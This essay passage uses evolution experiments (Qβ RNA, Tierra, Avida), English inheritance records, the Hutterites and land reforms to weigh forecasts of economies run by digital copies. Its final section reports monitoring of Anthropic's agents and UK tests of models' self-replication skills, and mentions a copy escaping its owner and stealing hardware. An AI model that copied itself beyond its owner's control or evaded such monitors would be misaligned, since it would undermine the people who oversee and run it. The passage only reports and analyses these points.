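*An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967) describes how Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois made RNA evolve without living cells. RNA is a chain-like molecule that carries the genes of some viruses. The researchers put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of nucleotides, the units of the chain. After twenty minutes they moved 8 per cent of the mixture into a fresh tube with more enzyme and nucleotides, and they repeated this until they had made 74 transfers. They cut the time between transfers in stages to five minutes, so that molecules that took longer to copy had less and less chance of reaching the next tube. All the copying took less than fourteen hours.

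The RNA soon lost the parts it needed as a virus but not for being copied in the tube. After the fourth transfer it no longer produced infectious virus, and by the 74th it had lost 83 per cent of its length. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, give the remaining length as 550 nucleotides out of 3,600. A later account, *Viruses and Evolution*, gives the modern figure of 4,217 nucleotides for the full genome, but its figure of 218 nucleotides left after 74 rounds doesn't match the papers from Spiegelman's laboratory. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of the original genes and kept the stretch that the copying enzyme recognises.

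A replicator's share of the population can also differ from its share of the resources. The short variant turned nucleotides into RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original did, and because each molecule was only 17 per cent as long, the number of molecules grew 15 times as fast. A tube that held equal weights of the two would contain about six short molecules for every long one, so the short ones would make up about 85 per cent of the molecules but only half of the material. If digital copies that need little hardware multiplied in the same way, counting copies would overstate how much of the economy they used.

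Time was the main constraint in the 1967 experiment, since the laboratory supplied plenty of nucleotides. Levisohn and Spiegelman later cut one of the four nucleotides to a fiftieth or a hundredth of its usual amount to see which variants would spread. At a hundredth, V-2, their fastest variant under normal conditions, doubled every 1.81 minutes. Ten transfers at a fiftieth produced a variant that doubled in 1.41 minutes, and forty more at a hundredth produced one that doubled in 1.16. The new variants were no shorter than V-2 and contained no less of the scarce nucleotide. They did better than V-2 when any of the four was scarce, perhaps because they folded differently and changed how the enzyme worked.

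Which traits survive depends on what is scarce, so selection doesn't always strip a replicator down. Hanson's prediction that competition would remove "frills" assumes that lineages compete on cost. If they compete on something else, such as reliability, some apparent frills may help them survive.

*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA did not replicate itself. It was copied by an enzyme that the experimenters supplied, much as software needs a computer that somebody else may own. The experimenters chose the conditions and could have stopped at any tube, so Boudry's comparison with domestication fits Spiegelman's laboratory well. Laboratories now breed molecules for properties they want, and *Protein engineering* treats the RNA experiment as a forerunner of these techniques. But although Spiegelman's group controlled the copying completely,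 the virus's genes disappeared because the group selected only for speed.

### Programs that compete for memory

Computer scientists and biologists have built worlds in which the replicators are programs. The biologist Thomas Ray described one of the best known, Tierra, in 1991. A program in Tierra is a short list of instructions that copies itself into free memory. The total memory is fixed, so once it fills up, programs can keep copying themselves only as others are removed. A routine that Ray called the reaper does this, removing mostly the oldest programs and those that make many errors.

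Ray wrote the first program himself, with 80 instructions. Copying errors produced shorter programs, which took less time to copy, so they became common. Some had only 45 instructions and lacked the part that does the copying. These parasites reproduced by running a neighbour's copying instructions. Programs that resisted the parasites then spread. The parasites can't take over because they need hosts.

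Avida, a later system, puts each program in a cell of a grid, where programs compete for space. In *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?*, an Avida population of 5,000 programs evolved for 14,000 generations from a handwritten ancestor. Programs reached high fitness mostly by completing logical computations, and less by replicating efficiently. This experiment is a closer match than the RNA experiment to copies that live on their wages, because the programs prospered by doing work that someone else had decided to reward.

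Marked and unmarked programs then competed in a population of fixed size, and each run continued until only one kind remained. This was certain to happen eventually, because chance alone will eliminate one of two equal kinds. A real advantage makes it happen sooner and makes the winner predictable.

Lenski's bacteria kept improving at a slowing rate with no apparent limit, and so did the organisms in Avida. Wiser (2015) found in his doctoral thesis that fitness followed the same power law in both the simplest and the most complex Avida environments he tried. He suggested that the pattern might be a general feature of evolving systems. But that generalisation rests on only two systems, and Avida was designed partly to imitate biological evolution.

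### When slower copiers win

The fastest replicator doesn't always take over. In 2001 Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and three colleagues, including Lenski, reported an Avida experiment with 40 pairs of populations. The two populations in a pair had the same ancestor, but one made copying errors at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the population with the lower error rate produced a dominant program that replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The team then made the two programs from each of these pairs compete at a range of error rates. At high enough error rates, the slower program won in all 12 pairs.

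Caltech, where Wilke worked, explained the result with a landscape where height represents replication speed. The fast program sits on a high, narrow peak, where almost any error causes a large drop in speed. The slow program sits on a lower but flatter peak, where most errors do little harm. The team called the result "survival of the flattest".

A small example shows where the change comes. Suppose the faster program makes 1.5 copies for every copy the slower one makes. Nine in ten errors are fatal to the faster one, but only three in ten are fatal to the slower. If there are on average U errors per copy, and they occur at random, the numbers of working copies are in the ratio

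1.5·e^(−0.9U) to e^(−0.3U).

The faster and slower programs produce working copies at the same rate when U, the average number of errors per copy, is about 0.68. At 0.75 errors per copy, the slower program produces about 0.80 working copies for every 0.76 the faster one produces. At one error per thousand copies, the faster program produces clearly more. These proportions are invented, but 0.75 is the error rate in the 5,000-program experiment.

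Wilke and Adami (2003) found that under some conditions the pressure towards robustness can outweigh the pressure towards speed, so that a population's average fitness rises while its members replicate more slowly. Biologists later repeated the idea with viruses, as *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes. A similar change occurred in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, a 2024 experiment with small neural networks that copy themselves imperfectly. Over the run, the proportion of fatal mutations fell and the proportion that did little or no harm rose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the mechanism for traits that vary by degrees, where a broad fitness peak can also beat a higher, narrower one.

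The effect disappears when errors are rare. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes a mutation rate below which the fitter type wins again, because few of its offspring mutate to lower fitness. Software with the checks that Shulman described would have an error rate far below any such threshold, so robustness against random copying errors would give it almost no advantage. Robustness against deliberate changes might matter more. If operators kept retraining and modifying their agents, an agent that still worked after most modifications could leave more successors than a better agent that most modifications ruined.

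Near-perfect copying would also remove the mutations that these experiments depended on. Each of Lenski's flasks began with practically identical bacteria, so without mutations selection would have had no differences to act on, and the bacteria would have been the same after 60,000 generations as at the start. Several of his populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and their fitness rose faster. But digital agents would start from many different designs and could change by learning, so selection among them would not depend on copying errors.

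### Boundaries and quotas

None of these replicators owned anything it could save, sell or leave to its successors. The closest thing to property was the enforced boundaries in some of the experiments.

For example, Lenski and colleagues found small but lasting differences in average fitness between the populations in their twelve flasks, and some of these differences came from mutation rates. An advantage of that size would let one lineage displace another within a flask, but it doesn't change how much glucose each flask receives. Because nobody mixes the flasks, the least fit population still receives a quarter of a milligram of glucose every morning, and its share of all the glucose in the experiment is the same as it was in 1988.

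Tierra has a weaker boundary. Only the program occupying a block of memory may write to it, so its neighbours can't overwrite it. They may still read and run its instructions, which is how parasites use their hosts. This protection ends when the reaper removes the program, and the freed memory goes to whichever program claims it next. Luis Zaman introduced more harmful parasites to Avida, which infect a host that performs the same computation and then usually take 80 per cent of its processing energy. The host keeps its cell on the grid but loses most of the cell's value. A human who held title to land but had lost effective control of the rent would be in much the same position.

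*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, set quotas differently. It used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, to train neural networks that were tiny by later standards. Each species of agents shared one network and played on several "islands", which were separate runs of the same game. After each round, the system moved more of a species' agents to the islands where they had scored well, though a term in the allocation formula kept some on the poorer islands.

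The name comes from the link between a group's returns and its later numbers on an island. But to limit computation, the team fixed the total number of agents in each species, so a species could grow on one island only by shrinking on another. One experiment had 960 agents in four species of 240, spread over 60 islands. The agents kept learning and the mix of species on each island could change, but each species remained a quarter of the total however well it played.

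The resulting crowding sometimes improved the agents. In a game about clams, an agent could settle immediately and earn a modest reward or swim a long way to a richer patch of food. Agents that trained alone settled immediately and never found the patches. In a crowd, agents that settled too close together got nothing, so they spread out and some reached the food. These agents still swam to it when the team later tested them alone. Most runs ended with about 32 agents on the best islands. In another game, agents did best when each ate only one type of shrub, and four species earned more than a single species, both in total and per agent. Crowding might similarly lead an economy to find better uses for its resources, though only until saturation.

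The boundaries in these experiments held because the people who enforced them were not competing. Bacteria can't break the glass or influence the person who pours the medium, and the game-playing agents had no way to change their quota. In an economy of humans and copies, the judges, police and voters who protect property rights would have interests of their own, and some of them might be copies.

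Bacteria also cannot plan ahead or agree with one another to grow less. A bacterium that left some glucose for the next day would only feed its neighbours. Humans and digital agents can write contracts and plan for heirs, so they might share a fixed resource in ways that bacteria cannot. They can also plan to seize the resource, or break an agreement when they expect to get away with it.

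## Historical evidence from populations near subsistence

For most of history, human populations were close to the largest their land could support. Unlike bacteria, people owned property, left wills and made laws. Their records help test two claims from the earlier sections: that lineages keep gaining and losing share after average income stops rising, and that a few owners can keep their property when many people around them have none.

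### Better technology, more people

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested Malthus's prediction that better technology before the Industrial Revolution increased the population but not income per person. Their model has the same form as the small model of copies, with land as the fixed resource and workers in place of copies, except that better technology counts as extra land. Each person spends a fixed fraction γ of income on children, and each surviving child costs ρ to raise. For simplicity, every child has one parent, so the population is constant when each person raises one child. This happens when income is ρ/γ.

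Suppose people spend a fifth of their income on children and a child costs 2. Income then settles at 10, where each person raises one child. If technology doubles, income rises, people raise more than one child each, and the population grows until income is back at 10 with twice as many workers. If people spent only a tenth of their income on children, income would settle at 20, with fewer people on the same land. The level at which income settles therefore depends on what people want as well as what they need to survive, much like Hanson's values limit for copies.

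To test the prediction, Ashraf and Galor needed a measure of technology that population growth had not caused. They used the number of years since most of a country's inhabitants took up farming, because early farmers got a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. They also measured the quality of each country's farmland. They compared countries on the same continent, allowing for latitude and access to coasts and rivers. Their population figures came from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas, and their income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. The effects below are elasticities, meaning the percentage change that goes with 1 per cent more years of farming or 1 per cent better land.

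| Year | Countries | Effect of farming history on density | Effect of farming history on income | Effect of land quality on density | Effect of land quality on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

In the data for 1500, a country with twice as long a history of farming had about two and a half times as many people per square kilometre and about 12 per cent more income per head. The effects on density are all statistically distinguishable from zero, unlike those on income. With only 31 countries, though, the margin of error on income is wide. The data for 1500 are compatible with an elasticity of income to farming history of about 0.4, which would make a country with twice the farming history about a third richer.

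Something else might have caused both early farming and dense population. Ashraf and Galor therefore isolated the variation in when farming began that came from how many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication each region had in prehistory. In the 96 countries with this information, the estimated effect of earlier farming on population density in 1500 rose from 1.39 to 2.08. They had too few income figures to do the same for income.

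The most serious criticism concerns the population figures. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's in every year before 1900. They also often inferred a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they assumed that old farming societies were densely populated, a regression of density on how long ago farming began partly recovers their assumption.

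The atlas also gives many figures for whole regions. Ashraf and Galor assigned the same density to every modern country in such a region, and three quarters of their Western Hemisphere countries got their figures this way. Guinnane calls these countries clones because they add observations without adding information, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published one. Nobody can rerun the study with correct population figures, because none exist. Guinnane did rerun a different study, which credited the potato with raising populations in the Old World, and its main result disappeared when he dropped the African clones.

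*Malthus was right* (Madsen, Robertson and Ye, 2019) supports Malthus's account with new population estimates for up to 17 countries going back to the year 900. *The Malthus delusion* (Persson, 2008) objects to using Malthus to explain nearly all of human history, as the economic historian Gregory Clark does. Incomes could be slow to return to equilibrium. They rose as much as threefold after the Black Death of 1348–50 by some estimates, and Europe was still unusually rich in the early modern period.

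This evidence moderately supports the idea that gains in a poor economy lead to a larger population. It is about whole countries, so it cannot show whether families within a stable population were displacing one another.

### Rich and poor families in England

Wills list both property and children, so they can show how wealth was related to family size. In some decades before 1780, more than 40 per cent of the men who died in four English counties left a will that still survives. In *Survival of the Richest*, Clark and Hamilton (2006) studied wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest. Because the economy hardly grew, the children of the rich could not all be as rich as their parents, so most social movement was downward.

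Clark and Cummins, in *Malthus to Modernity*, extended the work to 14,865 men who died between 1500 and 1914, most of them in Surrey, Essex and Suffolk. They measured each man's wealth by the income his property would yield, relative to the average wage in the year he died, and divided the men into ten equal bands by wealth. Among those who married before 1780, men in the richest band had 4.2 surviving children and men in the poorest had 2.4.

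Most of the difference came from births. Outside London, the richest third had about 5.8 births per marriage and the poorest third 4.2. Rich and poor brides were of similar ages, but rich wives had children closer together and kept having them for longer. About 67 per cent of the rich men's children were still alive when their fathers wrote wills, against 60 per cent of the poor men's. Rich men were also more likely to marry. About 12 per cent of the richest died without any sign of having had a wife, against 20 per cent of the poorest. Counting those bachelors, the richest band left about 3.7 children per man and the poorest about 1.9, slightly fewer than the two needed to replace a couple.

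If children fully inherited a difference that large, the descendants of the rich would grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 14 generations. But the rich could not pass on all their wealth to every child. If rich families married one another and divided their property equally among about four children, each couple in the next generation would have about half as much as their parents. Many descendants therefore dropped into lower wealth bands, where families were smaller.

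The evidence comes from wills, which well-off men were much more likely to leave. In 1862 about 65 per cent of high-status men left one, against 2 per cent of labourers and others of low status. Clark and Cummins compared 47 men who died that year and left wills with 48 who did not, and found that the two groups had almost the same number of children, an average of 1.98 and 2.02. But by then wealth no longer affected family size, so the comparison cannot show whether poor men with wills were typical of the poor before 1780. Older men also tend to have more wealth and more children, and allowing for age reduces the advantage of the richest band from 75 to 60 per cent.

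The pattern may not hold at the very top of society. Clark and Cummins mention an earlier finding that English ducal families had fewer surviving children than the average for most of the period from 1350 to 1729. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2017), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, account for people who never married or never had children, and find that the middle class had the evolutionary advantage. Prosperous farmers and merchants may therefore have increased their share of the population the most. England's population was also still growing in the period Clark and Hamilton studied, so it was not quite the static case the theory describes.

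Even so, the wills are good evidence that family lines can keep gaining and losing share while average income stands still. Property owners gained share because they used their property to raise more surviving children. Humans who own land and do not copy themselves would not be using their property to increase their numbers, and English property owners eventually behaved similarly.

### When the rich stopped having large families

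The demographic transition is the shift from large families to small ones that accompanied industrialisation. In England, historians usually date it to about 1890, a century after the Industrial Revolution began. Clark and Cummins found that the rich began having smaller families much earlier. Among men who married in the 1740s and 1750s, the richest third had about 46 per cent more surviving children than the poorest third. The gap fell to 19 per cent for marriages in the 1760s and 1770s, 7 per cent for those in the 1780s and 1790s, and close to zero after 1800.

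Men who married after 1780 had about 3.2 surviving children in all ten wealth bands. Compared with earlier marriages, the average had fallen by one child among the richest men and risen by 0.8 among the poorest. Rich and poor then had families of about the same size for roughly a century, until the rich began to have fewer children than the poor towards 1900.

Hanson calls low fertility a temporary aberration caused by rapid changes in how people live, and expects an inherited desire for many children to prevail eventually. He answers the objection that people also get their values from friends, teachers and books by arguing that openness to outside values can itself be inherited, so lineages that resist the idea of small families would spread. Bostrom similarly writes in *The Future of Humanity* that Malthus would eventually be proved right if present conditions were frozen, and that people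 might also evolve to avoid long years of education.

An invented example shows how fast this might happen. Suppose half of all couples have one child and the other half have three. The average couple has two, but the average child grows up in a family with 2.5 children, because large families contain more children. If children keep a fifth of the difference between their parents' family size and the average, the next generation will have 2.1 children per couple. If the spread of family sizes stayed the same, the average couple would have three children after about ten generations, or 300 years.

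The English families that had been having the most children, the rich, lost that lead within about two generations, although nothing had removed them from the population. This suggests that family size depends heavily on circumstances and passes only loosely from parent to child, which would slow the selection for larger families that Hanson describes. It doesn't refute him, because the effects of even a weakly inherited wish for children would add up over enough generations. The fall in fertility among the English rich is only about eight generations old, and it took place in a growing economy. Hanson expected selection among ordinary humans to lag behind growth until raw materials or new knowledge began to run out. Nobody has observed whether people keep having small families for thousands of years in an economy that does not grow.

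### The Hutterites

The Hutterites are the usual example of what selection might produce. They own their property in common and live in farming colonies in Canada and the northern United States. About 440 of those who left Russia in the 1870s chose communal life, and by the 1990s there were around 30,000 Hutterites. Their population grew by about 3.6 per cent a year, a rate that doubles a population every nineteen years.

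According to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, the sociologist John Hostetler found that 98 per cent of Hutterites stayed into the 1970s, compared with 85 to 90 per cent in Amish groups. This does not support Bostrom's claim that the Hutterites grew despite high rates of defection, for the decades when they grew fastest.

Hutterite families also now have fewer than the nine children that Hanson and Bostrom cite. Births per woman exceeded ten until the mid-twentieth century, began to decline in the 1960s, and fell to 4.8 by 1990. Anabaptist World quotes a 2010 history that attributes the change to later marriages, smaller families and more people leaving. Another suggested cause is that colonies now build to a standard plan with little room, whereas an Amish family can add to its house.

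Ignoring early deaths, a group multiplies in each generation by births per woman, times the fraction of children who stay, divided by two. With nine births and 98 per cent staying, the Hutterites multiplied by 4.4. With 4.8 births and 85 per cent staying, as among the Amish, they would still double. They would stop growing only if 58 per cent left at that birth rate, or if births fell to about 2.3 while 85 per cent stayed. The Hutterites still grow fast compared with the surrounding population, but their births per woman fell by about half within about thirty years. A forecast that extends their growth for six generations, like the earlier calculation in which such a group took over a population, therefore wrongly assumes that their birth rate stays constant.

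Neighbours also limited the Hutterites' growth by restricting their access to land, which they needed because a colony that becomes too large divides and the new colony needs its own land. The University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren* describes strong protests against their purchases of the best farmland, and neighbours blamed them for the decline of the family farm. Alberta restricted their land purchases by law from 1942 to 1972, although The Canadian Encyclopedia notes that they owned relatively little land. A slower-growing majority thus used its control of the law to protect its share of the land against a faster-growing minority.

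### Estates that lasted for centuries

In England, great landowners kept their estates together for centuries while the population around them multiplied. Primogeniture gave the land to the eldest son, and younger sons went into the church, the army, the law or trade, so having many descendants did not break up an estate. The heads of a landowning family could go from making up a tenth of their kin to a hundredth and still own the same land.

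Entail stopped the heir from selling the family's land. Under the strict settlement, a common form of entail from the seventeenth century, the head of the family held the estate only for his lifetime. When his eldest son came of age or married, the two usually agreed to settle the land on the son's future heir. Each generation had to renew the arrangement because English law did not allow anyone to tie up land forever. This kept estates together for a long time, and a government survey in the 1870s found that a few thousand owners still held most of the country's land.

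The estates shrank when the conditions that protected them changed. Cheap grain from North America reduced rents from the 1870s. An act of 1882 let life owners sell settled land, taxes on inheritance rose, and after the First World War many families sold farms, often to their own tenants. They lost share mainly through sales, as the section on selling titles describes, rather than seizure. The settlements protected them poorly because Parliament could alter them whenever it wished.

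Monasteries are an even closer parallel to humans who do not copy themselves. Monks and nuns had no heirs to divide their land, and their orders held large estates in England for centuries. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their property. The poor majority did not drive the seizure, and tens of thousands of people in the north rose against the king in 1536, partly to defend the monasteries. The Crown sold much of the land to gentry families, who then had a strong reason to oppose returning it.

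### Who took land from its owners

Several famous land reforms of the last 150 years removed owners more completely than the English taxes did.

| Place | When | Who carried it out | What the owners received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Mainly from 1903 | Parliament in London, after tenants had organised rent strikes | A price, which the state lent to the tenants |
| Russia | 1917–18 | Peasants who seized estates, then the Bolshevik government | Nothing |
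| Japan | 1946–50 | The government, under American occupation | A fixed price that inflation made almost worthless |
| China | Late 1940s to early 1950s | The Communist Party and village associations | Nothing, and many lost their lives |
| Taiwan | 1949–53 | The Nationalist government, newly arrived from the mainland | Bonds and shares in state companies |

In each of these cases, the government that ended the owners' hold did not depend on them. American officers in Japan had no estates there, and the Nationalists in Taiwan owed little to the island's landlords. Four of the five reforms also came during or soon after a war that had weakened or replaced the old state. Where landowners kept their influence, reform achieved less. After independence, Indian states abolished a class of large rent collectors and set limits on landholding, but many landowners evaded the limits, often with help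 from friends in the state legislature.

Landless and poor people were the majority in most farming societies for centuries, but their revolts usually failed, as the English rising of 1381 and the German Peasants' War of 1525 did. Their own actions mattered most in Ireland and Russia. Large numbers of Irish tenants stopped paying rent, so their landlords kept titles that produced little income. In Russia, peasants made up most of an army that was falling apart, so nobody was left to stop them from seizing land.

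We cannot estimate how often owners lose their land from five well-known reforms, because the many decades without seizures elsewhere leave no comparable record. A long period without seizures is also weak evidence of safety. If an owning class had kept its land for 500 years without a general seizure, the annual risk could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, which would give an even chance of losing everything within about 115 years. Choosing England as the example because its estates survived weakens the evidence further.

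### How far the comparison goes

English landowners sat in both houses of Parliament, served as local judges and commanded troops, so the people who enforced property law were largely the people who benefited from it. Humans in an economy of copies would start with similar control, but they might hand policing, law and defence to digital agents because the agents did the work better and more cheaply. They would then be more like Taiwan's landlords, whose property depended on a government that did not need them.

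Marriage also strengthened the old elites. A merchant who made a fortune could buy an estate and marry his daughter to a lord's son, so people rich enough to challenge the landowners often joined them instead. Humans and digital copies cannot marry and have children together. Digital agents could still buy land or shares, which would give them their own reasons to defend property titles, but humans would then be giving up part of their ownership share to protect the rest.

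In a related argument from history, Hanson wrote that revolt is more common where groups live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities, and slaves or sharply segregated classes. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but some of their best friends are tall, and blond people might be the next victims. He therefore advised letting emulations live, work, lend and trade with ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property. The land reforms only partly fit this pattern. Most Irish landlords were Protestant and most of their tenants were Catholic, but in Russia and China class was enough of a division for peasants to turn on landowners of their own nation, who often lived in the same district.

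The largest difference is that tenant populations grew slowly. Even England's most fertile families took a generation to double, which gave landowners and governments decades to raise rents, change laws or make concessions. Copies could multiply much faster while spare hardware lasted, and by saturation humans might already be a much smaller minority than any landowning class in these examples. There is no historical case of owners who kept their property as such a small minority.

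## Observations of how AI systems are copied today

No economy yet contains digital agents that can do most human jobs. But companies already run many copies of AI systems, so parts of the mechanism are visible in 2026. These systems are models, which developers train on data and store as a file of numbers called weights. Developers can make more copies of a model by loading the same weights onto more machines.

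### Who decides how many copies run

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a rare count of working AI agents. In August about 30,000 were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic decides how many agents to run there because it owns the model and pays for the machines. Outside the company, customers decide, and they pay for each agent they run. An agent can start further agents as part of its job, but these also run on hardware that the developer or the customer pays for.

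Nobody needs a copy's consent to start another, so nothing today corresponds to the income at which Hanson's lawyer would agree to be copied. Copying stops when whoever pays thinks one more copy is not worth its cost.

The figure of 30,000 is the number of places, not of individual agents. If the average agent ran for an hour, the same places would hold 720,000 different agents in a day, and these would resemble the short-lived workers Hanson expected. Nobody can calculate the human share of headcount without a count of all the copies running worldwide and an agreed way of counting them.

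Anthropic also restricts what the agents do. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measured. All these figures come from Anthropic and describe only Anthropic.

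### What a copy costs and who keeps the proceeds

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that defined the task, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

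The agents therefore cost about $22.50 an hour each, which is more than many people earn. This figure may include the cost of the experiments they ran, so the copies alone may have cost less. Even so, this is far from Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical case, in which the energy that sustains one person would run 120 copies. The agents' advantage in this experiment was that they achieved more, but the experiment covered a single task that Anthropic chose to publish.

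The agents received no wage, unlike the copies in the worked economy. The owner or customer pays their running cost directly and keeps the value of their work. If the result was worth $50,000 to Anthropic (an invented figure), the company gained $32,000 after running costs, and the nine agents gained nothing they could save or invest.

### How a model line ends

A model stops running when its owner withdraws it. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 13 February. It had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, around the release of GPT-5, and brought it back after some paying users objected. A withdrawn model line can return because the owner still has the weights, much as Lenski's frozen bacteria can grow again when researchers thaw them. The users could only ask for GPT-4o's return because they had no copy of the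 weights to run themselves.

A model removed from ChatGPT can remain in use elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March but continued to sell access to it through its API, the service that lets customers' own programs use a model. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it shuts down most models and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. The notice gives customers time to plan but does not entitle the model to keep running.

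When an AI developer retires a model, it can also retire the versions derived from it. Customers can pay OpenAI to finetune a model, which means training it further on their own examples so that it does a narrower job better. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026 includes the finetuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several other models along with the originals. A customer's finetuned model may still be doing profitable work, but it runs on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI decides when to shut it down.

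One reason for these retirements is a shortage of hardware. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* gives removal dates of 27 June for GPT-4.5 and 26 August for o3, and it-daily's *Easing Compute Capacity Constraints* explains that OpenAI wanted to free data-centre capacity for newer models. Selection theory predicts this replacement in a full world, but it can also happen in a growing economy because a company has a limited number of machines at any given time.

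### Buyers as breeders

Customers' spending affects which models are worth keeping. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces an estimate from the credit card company Ramp of how its business customers divided their spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Opus 4.8 received 28 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 received 8.3 per cent and Fable 5 received 8 per cent. Willison thinks the price of Fable 5 made it less popular. Opus 5, released on 24 July, received 3.5 per cent. If total spending was even through the month, it received about 14 per cent of spending in its first eight days.

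A new line can take share from older ones much faster than any of the bacteria did, because buyers can switch as soon as they hear of it. Shares of spending can differ from shares of headcount, though. If an hour of Fable 5 cost twice as much as an hour of Sonnet 4.6, the nearly equal spending on the two would buy about twice as many hours of Sonnet.

The market for programming agents is more concentrated. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts 136 million contributions by identifiable agents to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anthropic's Claude Code made 77 per cent of them, and the top three products made 91 per cent. The count is rough because a single contribution may be a large batch of changes for one product and a small automatic save for another, and it excludes private projects. A product is also not the same as a lineage,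 since one product can run models from several developers. Still, the pattern is closer to Hanson's forecast of a few lineages doing most of the work than to a market with thousands of equal competitors.

Boudry's comparison with domestication fits this market well, with buyers in the role of the breeders.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run copies, modify them and publish the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. People who upload a modified model can tag it with the name of the model they started from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees.

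IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen children were quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely so the model runs on cheaper hardware. The other five were finetuned. Only two of the eighteen, both finetuned, had children of their own. Some other families reached nearly 40 generations.

To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of finetuned models, such as licence, language and task, as a rough equivalent of genes. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But siblings, which are models finetuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled that parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because each sibling would differ from the parent by its own errors but from another sibling by the errors of both. The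 people who modify models must therefore be changing many of them in the same direction.

| Trait | Usual direction of change from parent to child | How common or large |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From restrictive or commercial terms to open ones | 15% of children have a different licence |
| Language | From many languages to a few, mostly English | Child models list far fewer languages |
| Documentation | Shorter, and more often produced automatically | About half the parent's length |
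| Task | From basic processing through text generation to classification | 23% of children have a different task |

If 15 per cent of descendants changed licence each generation and none changed back, only about 44 per cent would still have the original licence after five generations. Copying errors would cause much slower change, so this supports Bostrom's point that accurate copying doesn't prevent new variants.

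The study is good evidence of inheritance with directed change, but weaker evidence of selection. English may spread because developers keep converting multilingual models to English-only ones, even if English-only models have no more descendants than the rest. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that pressure from markets and developers' habits caused the changes. Their trees also leave out untagged parents, and some of the shorter documentation may result from changes to the website. Most importantly, the study counts published files, not the copies in use, and a single popular file might run on a million machines.

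Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms. When a modified version has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers are drawn to openness more than they fear legal action. A company that publishes a model's weights may keep its legal rights over derived models but have little control over them, and it cannot retire a model that other people run on their own computers.

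### Copying without an owner's permission

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models' success rate on some component skills of self-replication rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. These were controlled tests with simplified tasks, so the results do not show that a model could copy itself in real conditions. A copy that escaped its owner's control would also need hardware to run on, which it would have to pay for or steal.

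### Whether an AI system can own anything

No legal system appears to recognise an AI system as an owner of property. An agent can operate a bank account or hold the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, but the money legally belongs to some person or organisation. Software might still control money in practice if nobody else had the key.

Several American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts and sue. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, lists laws passed in Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Legislators in at least six other states have introduced bills. Oklahoma's bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after 21 April.

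Missouri's bill would explicitly bar AI systems from owning property, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban*. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny them legal personhood and, according to an official analysis by the Ohio Legislature, void any attempt to give an AI system a leadership position in a business. The leadership provision matters because whoever runs a company controls its property without having to own it.

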